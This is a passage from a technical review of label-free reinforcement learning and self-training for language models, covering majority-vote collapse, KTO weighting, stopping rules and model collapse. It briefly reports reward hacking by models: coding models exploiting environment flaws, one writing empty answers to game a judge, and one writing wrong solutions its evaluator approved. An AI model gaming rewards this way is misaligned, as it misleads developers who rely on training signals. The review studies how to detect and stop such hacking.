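Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority-vote labels and on correct labels. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard held-out problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change, so training on some problems did help with others. But on all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels, compared with 84.5% with correct labels. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote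 labels and 26.2 with correct labels, so most of the benefit still came from giving the favoured answer more often.

This theory fits the AIME result imperfectly. Those runs used 30 questions per batch, but in Wilson and colleagues' measurements on a different model, the shared signal starts to dominate only at 40 or 50. The runs also repeated the same questions 100 times, and Wilson and colleagues expect repetition to let errors build up. The result on the 32 problems with wrong majorities from He and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with that expectation, unless the accumulated errors mostly affect the repeated questions.

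### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

If shared weights let errors cancel, they can also spread a mistake to every question. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, builds a small model of this process. Each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the logit of "+" on question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ affects them all, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or format. With votes of three samples and $p$ as the probability of "+", the average push on a question is

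$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This push is zero at $p = 0.5$, grows as one answer becomes more likely, peaks when that answer reaches 79%, and then fades. Suppose half the questions lean towards "+" and half towards "−", and chance tilts them all slightly towards "+". Below 79%, the tilt strengthens the push on the "+" questions and weakens the opposite push on the "−" questions, so the tilt grows. Above 79%, these effects reverse and the tilt shrinks.

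The outcome is a race. Each $u_i$ gets only its own question's share of the training signal, $1/N$, so questions take longer to become confident when there are more of them. The shared $v$ gets the signal from every question, and its growth rate does not depend on $N$. A larger dataset gives the tilt more time to take over before the questions settle. Collapse becomes likely above

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

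where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance tilt, $a$ the initial logit of the preferred answers, and $F^*$ the peak push. In Ding's simulations the numerator behaves like a constant of about 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the formula gives about 500 questions, close to the 536 Ding found by simulation. At 73% confidence it gives about 4,500, and above 79% there is no limit.

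That would explain why base models, which start out less confident, tend to collapse before their fine-tuned versions. But the evidence comes from simulations and a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. Removing the shared direction from that network prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Individual outcomes were harder to predict. The best forecast from the untrained network was on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, and one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. When Ding added a reward for keeping "+" and "−" balanced across the batch, the network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over.

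Ding's theory and Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible if the errors start out unrelated and gradually come to share a direction. Wilson and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for correct gradients, so they were accumulating slightly faster than they would by chance. The disagreement about data is clearer. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, whereas the dataset-size experiments support using a small set that the model sees many times.

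### Random rewards as a control

A rise in accuracy does not show that the model learned anything from votes or confidence. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that even random rewards improved some Qwen models. A random reward has no information about which answer is right, and its updates should average out to zero. Consistent gains must therefore come from something else, such as the details of the algorithm or abilities that almost any further training would bring out.

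Most of the positive results above come from Qwen models. The comparison with the base model's majority vote used two Qwen models and included no random-reward run, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise from 50.8% to 68.1% depended on the votes. Contamination is also a concern, because a model that saw the contest answers during pretraining may need little further training to produce them. Wilson and colleagues checked their hard test problems against the training set and found three exact or near duplicates, which did not change the result, but this check did not cover the pretraining data.

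A convincing test of a proposed reward would compare it with a random reward on the same model, questions and number of steps, and then repeat the comparison on another model family. Wilson and colleagues did part of this. In both Llama and Qwen, their random reward had essentially no alignment with the correct update at any batch size, while the majority vote had nearly full alignment. But they measured this for single updates, and their full training runs used only a Qwen model.

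### Curricula, frozen labels and weighted votes

Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, selected by either the base model's accuracy or the size of the majority among its answers. Only the first method requires correct answers. Both delayed collapse through three passes over the data, and the model became about as accurate as one trained on the full set with correct labels. Ding's theory would predict this, because questions with large majorities are the least likely to be part of a shared drift. The drawback, as with confidence filters in general, is that the selection removes hard questions along with unreliable labels.

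Another approach is to freeze the labels. Shafayat and colleagues computed the majority answers once with the base model and trained against them while the model kept sampling new solutions. Training was much more stable, with similar accuracy. A model that gives every question the same answer no longer scores well, because the labels do not change to match it. However, Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels delivered far less of the update that correct labels would give, even though they were nearly as accurate as fresh votes. Fresh votes may be better for short training runs and frozen labels for long ones.

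The model has to generate new solutions as it trains. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled solutions to 1,024 problems once, then updated the model 1,024 times using the stored solutions and rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, but accuracy on all three contests fell to zero.

Other methods try to improve the vote. COMPASS, from Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, gives each sample a weight of

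$$c(y) = \exp(-\text{std}_t\, d_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at position $t$, and std is the standard deviation over the whole solution. In Xing and colleagues' data, correct solutions had larger and steadier gaps. The weight measures only steadiness, though, so a solution in which the model hesitates equally at every token gets full weight.

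The formula also limits the effect of the weights. The gap lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5 and the weights range only from 0.61 to 1. In the divisibility example, the five votes for 28 have a total weight of at least 3.0 and the two votes for 24 have at most 2, so 28 always wins. Weighting could reverse a four-to-three vote. COMPASS scales down the reward by at most 39% when the most confident sample disagrees with the winner. It also adds a reward for decisive choices at uncertain tokens, which is another reward for confidence.

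*SpeCal* (2026) adjusts the updates, because some are more reliable than others, and leaves the vote and the reward unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from several studies that stabilisers with no outside signal can delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

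## Setting weights, learning rates and stopping points

Most training recipes come from runs with correct labels, where settings that make the model fit its labels faster usually also make it more accurate, at least until it starts memorising. With automatic labels, those settings also make the model fit the labeller's mistakes faster. When the model generates its own labels, every update also changes the next batch of labels. A learning rate or number of rollouts that worked well with an answer key can therefore ruin a run without one.

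### Balancing desirable and undesirable marks

Programs rarely mark equal numbers of answers as good and bad, and developers often increase the imbalance when they choose their data. In *LaneRoPE*, Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on right and wrong solutions with a variant of KTO, a loss for training on individually marked answers. They kept only questions on which at most half of the model's eight solutions were right, so at least half of the solutions in the pool were wrong.

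With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting KTO's two weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

For one desirable answer to every ten undesirable ones, the rule gives $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. In a test of the rule, a Llama-7B model trained with 90% of the desirable answers removed and $\lambda_D$ set to 13.33 still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

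Ethayarajh and colleagues found the interval by experiment, and it is only a rough guide. On balanced data, equal weights gave 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and $\lambda_D = 1.33$ gave 45.4%, though both settings are inside the interval. The same change lowered the score on grade-school mathematics by only 1.5 points. The interval favours producing good answers over avoiding bad ones, and they suggest giving more weight to avoiding bad answers for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

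Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 answers as desirable, all correctly, and 10,000 as undesirable, with 5% of the undesirable marks wrong. Training then makes 500 good answers less likely. At the start of training, every answer is at KTO's reference point, so how strongly training pushes each answer up or down depends only on its weight, and we can add the weights up.

| $\lambda_D$ | $\lambda_U$ | Push up on good answers | Push down on bad answers | Push down on good answers |
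|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 15 | 1 | 15,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

With equal weights, good answers get one unit of downward push for every two units upward. The recommended weights change this to one for every 20 or 30. The weights in the last row differ from those in the second only in overall scale, which acts like a change in the learning rate.

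This works if the 500 wrongly marked answers resemble the 1,000 desirable ones. Suppose the classifier mistakes medical words for obscenity, so that all 500 are medical answers, while only 20 of the desirable ones are. Even with $\lambda_D = 15$, medical answers get a push of 300 up and 500 down. The developer would need a $\lambda_D$ above 25 to reverse that, and couldn't tell this from the counts of marks. A large $\lambda_D$ also makes errors among the desirable marks more harmful. If 5% of those marks were wrong, 50 bad answers with a weight of 15 would get a total upward push of 750.

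### Learning rate and β

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that its best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with DPO's default of $5\times10^{-7}$. They attribute the difference to KTO's rewards, which tend to be much smaller when measured from its reference point. Gradient size is probably not the main reason. With the same $\beta$ and weights of 1, KTO's initial gradient on an answer is half the size of DPO's, but the optimisers they used (RMSProp and AdamW) largely cancel constant factors like that.

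They also warn that the best $\beta$ for DPO may not be the best for KTO, although $\beta$ multiplies the answer's log-ratio in both losses. In KTO, $\beta$ also affects which answers the model can still learn from, because it sets how quickly the push fades on either side of the reference point. For an answer whose log-ratio is 20 away from that point, the push is 42% of its maximum at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.02% at $\beta = 0.5$. They suggest 0.1 as a default, a lower value for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and up to 0.5 for a model that already performs very well. These values come from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are now old. With noisy marks, a low $\beta$ is a trade-off because the model keeps learning from marks that contradict its current log-ratios, including the wrong ones.

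Developers can check the learning rate by looking at the average log-ratios, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call implied rewards. Ideally, the average falls for undesirable answers and rises or stays flat for desirable ones. If it falls for both, the learning rate is too high.

With automatic marks, this check doesn't show what happens to good answers wrongly marked undesirable. The 500 such answers in the example count towards the *undesirable* average, where a fall looks like success. If the developer checks 1,000 of the undesirable marks by hand, they should find about 50 good answers, enough to plot as a separate line.

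### Four settings in majority-vote training

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse that follows when a model learns from its own majority answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, changing one setting at a time. By default, each step used 64 questions with 8 rollouts each, a temperature of 1.0, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and no KL penalty. One pass through the data took about 270 steps.

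| Setting | Values | Result with the majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.8 were unstable; 1.2 stayed stable for longer but peaked lower; 1.0 did best overall |
| Mini-batch size | 1 to 64 | Size 1 failed within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| KL penalty | None or $\beta = 0.005$ | The penalty delayed failure by about 40 steps |
| Rollouts per question | 4 to 32 | 32 failed within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 4 and 8 lasted the whole pass |

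Temperature changes how often the less common answers appear in the vote. If a model gives three single-token answers with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% at a temperature of 1, it samples them 70%, 29% and 1% of the time at 0.6, and 57%, 36% and 7% of the time at 1.2. A low temperature therefore gives a correct minority answer less chance to win, and the model settles sooner on the answer that was most common early in training. A high temperature makes the less common answers appear more often but adds noise.

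With more rollouts, the model's most common answer wins the vote more reliably. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first wins 65% of votes with 4 rollouts, 71% with 8, 79% with 16 and about 87% with 32. With an answer key, more rollouts give a better estimate of which solutions to reinforce. When labels come from the vote, more rollouts also reinforce a wrong answer more consistently if it is the most common one. He and colleagues recommend 8 as a compromise, although 4 did about as well on some measures. The evidence that 8 is safe covers only those 270 steps, about 50 more than the run with 16 rollouts lasted.

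Mini-batch size determines how many updates the model makes before it samples again. With 64 questions per step, a mini-batch of 64 gives one update and a mini-batch of 1 gives 64. He and colleagues attribute the rapid failure to stale rewards, because after the first few updates the model is learning from an earlier version's votes. But 20 steps at size 1 also contain 1,280 updates, while their most stable run, at one update per step, would have made only about 1,000 before it failed. Staleness may therefore be only part of the cause. Lowering the learning rate along with the mini-batch size would help separate the effect of staleness from that of the number of updates, but they kept the learning rate fixed.

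The KL penalty did little, and He and colleagues conclude that it cannot stabilise a reward that keeps changing with the model. The reward sharpens the model while the penalty pulls it back, which made training more variable. However, they tried only one penalty strength, $\beta = 0.005$, which is very weak. By the formula for the optimum, it lets the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a fixed reference model, an answer that starts at a probability of 60% could not rise above 92%. A penalty that strong might well prevent collapse, but it would also limit the gain on questions where the majority is right.

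### Exceptions, and the failure near step 1,000

The rewards based on entropy and sequence probability responded to mini-batch size and the number of rollouts much as the majority vote did, but lasted longer at a temperature of 1.2. The effect of the number of rollouts is harder to explain for these rewards, because one rollout's score does not depend on the others. Perhaps averaging over more rollouts makes the updates less noisy.

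Self-certainty was the exception in He and colleagues' experiments. Mini-batch size barely affected it, and it stayed stable with any number of rollouts. At a temperature of 1.2, entropy stayed high and accuracy was lower than at 1.0. They attribute the stability to the way self-certainty compares whole distributions. But self-certainty also improved the model very little, and a reward that hardly changes the model will look robust to almost any setting.

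Combining the most stabilising choices only postponed the majority-vote collapse to around step 1,000. Ding's theory of shared drift suggests why tuning might delay failure without preventing it. The learning rate multiplies both the sharpening of individual questions and the growth of the shared drift, so lowering it slows both but hardly changes which one prevails. In this theory, batch size affects the critical number of questions only logarithmically, and not at all if the learning rate rises in proportion to batch size. Ding also finds that larger votes should not make collapse begin at a smaller dataset size. This doesn't contradict the sweep, which measured how soon a run fails with one fixed dataset.

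Changing the training method may help more than tuning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a method that masks the answer tokens during training stayed close to the results of training with correct labels for 10 epochs, while majority voting fell to near-zero accuracy. The answer tokens are a small part of each solution, but the vote depends on them alone, so changing them is the most direct way for training to raise the reward. The result makes it less certain that every run eventually collapses, although epochs on one dataset are not comparable with steps on another.

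The sweep's exact numbers probably don't transfer to other models. He et al. ran majority-vote training with the best settings on 11 Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to fail sooner. Qwen3-1.7B trained much longer before failing than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant trained about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. A developer who tunes on a small model to save money may therefore choose settings that are too aggressive for the large one.

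### Validation by the same labeller

When developers have correct labels, they choose settings by training several models and keeping the one that scores best on held-out questions. If the held-out labels come from the same labeller as the training labels, a model that copies the labeller's errors can score best.

Suppose a labeller answers 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. Model A copies the labeller perfectly. Model B is right on 770 of those 800 questions and on 130 of the 200 that the labeller got wrong.

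| | Score against the labeller | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% |
| Model B | 84% | 90% |

Model B loses points on the 130 questions where it is right and the labeller is wrong. A developer who compares learning rates, weights or checkpoints this way will choose Model A, and adding more held-out questions would only make that wrong choice more certain.

Burns and colleagues measured how much this hurts accuracy in their experiments with weak teachers and strong students. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The student was learning the teacher's general pattern of mistakes. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the student had not seen any example twice.

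On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the best score on correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between teacher and ceiling than training to the end. It also recovered 10 points more than stopping at the step with the best score on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the gain from stopping on correct labels. For predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred, stopping on correct labels typically added around 5 points.

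Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and say it is not a valid method, because their experiment simulates a future in which nobody has the correct labels. They add that picking the best of several noisy measurements slightly overstates the result. But the experiment gives developers who can get a few hundred correct labels today a good reason to use them to decide when to stop training.

### Model Collapse Step

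He et al. use collapse to choose a base model. They train each candidate on its own majority votes and record the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Across seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct labels. The Model Collapse Step predicted this gain at least as well as the difference between the model's pass@256 and pass@1.

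The test takes little compute because the run is meant to fail quickly. With mini-batches of size 1, the seven models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven with correct labels took 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. That estimate assumes 32 questions per step, and using their default of 64 would reduce the ratio to 2.8.

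They also say that the test needs no correct labels, but their definition of reward accuracy contradicts this. It is the share of rollouts for which the majority-vote reward equals the reward that the correct answer would give:

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r_{\text{maj}}(y_{i,j}) = r_{\text{true}}(y_{i,j})\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions and $N$ is the number of rollouts per question. In the divisibility example, five samples ended in 28, two in the correct 24 and one in 26. Majority voting rewards the five incorrect samples ending in 28 and gives no reward to the two correct ones. Only the sample ending in 26 gets the right reward, so reward accuracy is 1/8. Reward accuracy would be 0 if all eight samples ended in 28 and 1 if all eight ended in 24. In both cases the majority-vote reward is 1 for every sample, so a developer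 who doesn't know the correct answer cannot tell them apart.

The claim may mean that majority-vote *training* needs no correct labels, but finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% does need them. A few hundred labelled questions would be enough to detect such a complete failure. A developer could also watch for a sign that needs no labels, such as the model giving the same final answer to most questions in a batch. He and colleagues did not test whether such a sign would rank models equally well. The need for labels matters less for the test's main purpose, because anyone planning reinforcement learning with correct labels must already have some.

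The ranking of the seven models is also less precise than it looks. Three models failed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. The order of the three early failures depends on gaps of only a few steps. Because the test uses deliberately harsh settings, it does not show when a normal run should stop.

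*SimHack* (2026) predicts the step at which detectable reward hacking becomes dominant in reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where models can often exploit flaws in the environment. A simulator learns the timing from a handful of smaller runs, then predicts the onset step under new settings. Its predictions of the median onset step had a relative error of 11.3%, and the method worked across differences in model size, learning rate and number of rollouts. However, it needs reference runs in which someone can detect the hacking, and these may not be available for self-labelled mathematics without an answer key.

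### When to stop

The most dependable stopping rule uses a small set of correct labels that the model never trains on. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance could easily explain a drop to 57% but not one to 45%. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky ones. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would be about 6 points too high, so the developer needs a second labelled set to estimate the final accuracy.

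The labelled questions should come from the same source as the unlabelled ones. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes occasional runs in which reward hacking continued on the unlabelled data while the labelled data gave reasonable signals, so an audit of the labelled set alone would have missed it. In these runs the model wrote little or nothing and showed no reasoning.

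Developers can measure some warning signs at every step without labels, but different failures change them in opposite directions.

| Sign | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Falling entropy | Repetition under self-certainty | Drift towards high entropy under CoReward, which votes across rephrased questions |
| Large KL divergence from the starting model | Repetition under self-certainty | Majority-vote collapse |
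| Shorter answers | Very brief answers under a sequence-probability reward | Repetition that pads the answer |

The first two rows come from the 10-epoch runs in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Another problem with entropy is that it also falls in successful training, though He and colleagues saw it fall faster with majority votes than with correct labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports answers becoming both too short and too long when the reward came from models that score each step of a solution. One such model led Qwen2.5-7B to write trivial responses, and another led it to put the whole solution into a single long step. An alarm on answer length should therefore have both a lower and an upper limit.

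A developer can set such limits from the healthy part of the run. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proposes an alarm when its measure of collapse moves more than three standard deviations from its values in healthy training. For example, if the average answer length in a batch is typically 800 tokens in healthy training, with a standard deviation of 60, the alarm would sound below 620 or above 980. Normally distributed readings cross such limits by chance about 3 times in 1,000 steps, so it makes sense to wait for several alarms in a row. The limits also have to move if answer length changes gradually during healthy training.

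In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping a Llama2-7B run when an automatic detector found reward hacking produced a better model than adding a KL penalty, which restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. But GPT-4 both judged the models and identified the hacking, so the two measurements may share errors.

It also helps to track the gap between the proxy reward and the audited reward, which is the reward that correct labels would give on the same questions. This gap can grow while the model improves. For example, a model's majority answer might be right on 60% of questions, while its single answers are right 50% of the time and 65% of its samples agree with the majority. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, agreement, which is the proxy reward here, rises to 100% and accuracy rises to 60%. The gap then grows from 15 to 40 points.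 A developer who stopped training as soon as the gap grew would lose most of the gain in accuracy.

It is therefore better to use the gap as a reason to audit more often, and to stop training when the audited reward falls by more than chance would explain while the proxy reward holds or rises. The developer can then return to the saved checkpoint with the best audited reward. Audits must be frequent enough for the settings in use. In the harsh runs that measured the Model Collapse Step, an audit every 50 steps would have come too late for three of the seven models.

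Stopping training early doesn't fix a flawed reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about a model that learned to write wrong solutions its evaluator would approve. Stopping when validation accuracy peaked avoided the collapse in accuracy, but the evaluator could still be fooled. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, kept training stable. A developer with few correct answers may therefore do better to use some in training than to save them all for deciding when to stop.

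## Repeated training on a model's own answers

A developer can also train a model on its own answers to a set of questions, have the updated model answer the questions again, and repeat the process. Something similar happens by accident when a new model trains on web text that earlier models wrote. Models can lose variety and accuracy over such rounds, which researchers call model collapse. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how fast this happens and whether it is inevitable. Much of the conflict comes from details such as how a program samples the answers and how many times the model trains on each one.

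### Why the average update is zero

Suppose a model trains with cross-entropy on answers $y$ drawn exactly from its own distribution $p_\theta$. The average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question using a single logit and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. It draws "yes" 70% of the time, and training then pushes the logit up by 0.3. It draws "no" the other 30% of the time, and training pushes the logit down by 0.7. The pushes cancel on average, since $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.3 \times 0.7$.

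So training on exact samples should not, on average, make a model more confident or more accurate. Any steady drift must come from the loop departing from this ideal. Keeping only majority answers is one such departure, which is why majority voting can improve a model when plain self-training can't.

The argument applies only to the parameters that generated the answers, because after one update the stored answers are no longer exact samples from the current model.

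### Losing rare answers by chance

Even when the average update is zero, the model can still change at random. Suppose the model gives an unusual answer with a probability of 1%, and a program draws 100 answers. The chance that the unusual answer never appears is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the next model copies the proportions in the sample exactly, the answer's probability falls to zero and stays there in every later round.

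The sampling is unbiased, so the answer's average share across many runs stays at 1%. But after five rounds, about 73% of the runs have lost the answer, and its average share in the rest is nearly 4%. Drawing 1,000 answers per round cuts the risk of losing a 1% answer to about 1 in 23,000 per round, though an answer with a probability of 0.1% is then as likely to be lost as the 1% answer was with the smaller sample.

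Language models don't copy proportions exactly. A real model uses the same weights for every question, and its softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so it can sometimes recover an answer that was missing from one sample.

### Five rounds on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how repeated training on a model's own answers affects its confidence as well as its accuracy. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its answers for two epochs (passes through the data). After each round, they tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. They ran the main comparisons with three random seeds.

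The model was overconfident from the start, with an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573. Anything that lowered its confidence would therefore have improved its expected calibration error (ECE), even if the confidence became no more informative. To avoid this, Sumit and colleagues first fitted a temperature of about 10.5 on half of the test questions. They kept it fixed for five rounds and then measured average confidence minus accuracy, which they call the drift, on the other half.

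Accuracy and AUROC barely fell, from 0.573 to 0.567 and from 0.711 to 0.704 respectively. The drift was +0.049, so the model had become clearly overconfident. The average entropy per token of its generated answers fell by 60% between round 0 and round 4, from 0.293 to 0.117.

The most confident answers also became less reliable. Accuracy on the fifth of the test questions where the model was most confident fell from 0.867 (104 of 120) to 0.800 (96 of 120). This is a difference of only eight questions, but average precision, a ranking measure that gives the most weight to the most confident answers, also fell, from 0.782 to 0.741, and that fall was statistically clear in each of the three seeds. The error rate of pseudo-labels taken from the top fifth would have risen from 13% to 20%, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

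The fall in entropy probably overstates how much the model changed in general. The team measured entropy on the 3,000 questions the model had trained on, so some of the fall may come from the model memorising its own earlier answers.

### Two passes and a truncated tail

The loop departed from the zero-gradient ideal in two ways.

One was top-p sampling, a common setting that draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.95. If the top token has a probability of 0.96, the sampler always picks it. Each time, training pushes its logit up by 0.04, and no other token is ever drawn to push it back down. The top token's probability was above the cut-off for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, because the model had become more confident. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that low temperatures also remove rare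 content from the generated data.

The other departure was training on each answer twice. In the yes-or-no example, the model's entropy starts at 0.611. With steps of size 1 on the logit, one pass over one sampled answer lowers the entropy to 0.594 on average, and a second pass over the same answer lowers it to 0.552. If the model instead trains once on each of two separately drawn answers, the entropy falls only to 0.584, because the two answers sometimes disagree and move the logit in opposite directions.

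Sumit and colleagues removed the departures one at a time. The standard loop kept 79.5% of the entropy per round. Switching off top-p raised this to 85.6%, and training for a single pass raised it to 94.4%. A single pass also halves the number of training steps, so they ran a control that trained twice on half of the answers. The control kept 88.1%, which suggests that repeating answers reduces entropy even when the number of steps is the same. With both a single pass and exact sampling, the entropy barely changed, from 0.292 in round 0 to 0.296 in round 4.

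That last run is the best evidence for the zero-gradient argument, though it had only one seed. It also shows a limit of the argument, since keeping confidence stable on one kind of output evidently doesn't keep it stable on another. The entropy of the model's generated answers stayed flat, but its calibrated confidence on the multiple-choice test ended 0.073 below its accuracy.

### Comparing the remedies

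The table shows the results after five rounds for every version run with three seeds. Accuracy on the whole test was between 0.563 and 0.569 for all of them.

| Training method | Entropy kept per round | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 0.711 | 0.867 |
| Standard loop | 0.795 | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Half the answers, two passes | 0.881 | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 |
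| All answers, one pass | 0.944 | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.833 | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 0.858 | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | 0.969 | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.902 | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half reference answers | 1.313 | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

No method did well on both drift and AUROC. A single training pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus each kept the model close to calibrated but did not clearly improve its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The focal loss and the extra samples improved the ranking but left the model underconfident. Replacing half of the answers with the dataset's reference answers, a standard defence against model collapse, made the model more underconfident than any other method did.

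The zero-gradient calculation helps explain the two losses, which both give less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. For a two-way choice and exact samples, the average push on the favoured answer's logit is as follows.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Cross-entropy | Truncated at 0.9 | Focal, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.048 | −0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.108 |
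| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 |

Truncated cross-entropy lowers confidence only above its threshold, where the loss ignores the favoured answer but the model still learns from the alternatives. This may roughly offset the sharpening from top-p and repeated passes. The focal loss lowers confidence at every level in the table, so its overshoot is not surprising.

Most of the overshoot is easy to correct. For each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on unlabelled test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. With the focal loss, this lowered the ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, about the same as for the standard loop, and the model kept its advantage in ranking. When half the answers were reference answers, the ECE fell from 0.192 to 0.074. The developer needs labels once, to calibrate the starting model, although Sumit and colleagues describe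 the method as label-free.

When the model trained only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, the drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This is the expected direction, because confidence filters select the answers with the least entropy, but the evidence is weak because the test used only one seed.

The differences in AUROC are only 0.02 to 0.04, and the reported p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons. With three seeds, the study could not separate the benefit of the focal loss from that of training less. It tested the remedies on one small model and repeated only the recalibration on an 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy never fell, so the results give little evidence about which remedy would prevent a fall.

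### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained Gaussian mixtures, image autoencoders and the language model OPT, which is small by today's standards, on the outputs of earlier generations. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the result as an early stage, in which errors accumulate and the model drifts from the true distribution, and a late stage, in which rare events disappear for good.

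In many early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new text to all the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size for the next. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Under replacement, sampling at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0 made the loss rise faster.

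Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the team let a fully synthetic dataset grow at the same rate, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. The original TinyStories data therefore mattered, even though it came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than from people.

A calculation with linear regression gives the same ordering. Suppose each fit adds an error of size $v$ from the noise in its data. Under replacement, the errors simply add up, so the total after $n$ fits is $nv$. Under accumulation, the batch added in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the dataset. Its noise enters the fit at $1/i$ of its strength, and the squared error at $1/i^2$:

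$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

For a growing but fully synthetic dataset, the terms shrink like $1/i$, so the sum grows like the logarithm of $n$. After 100 rounds, the three totals are $100v$, about $5.2v$ and about $1.6v$.

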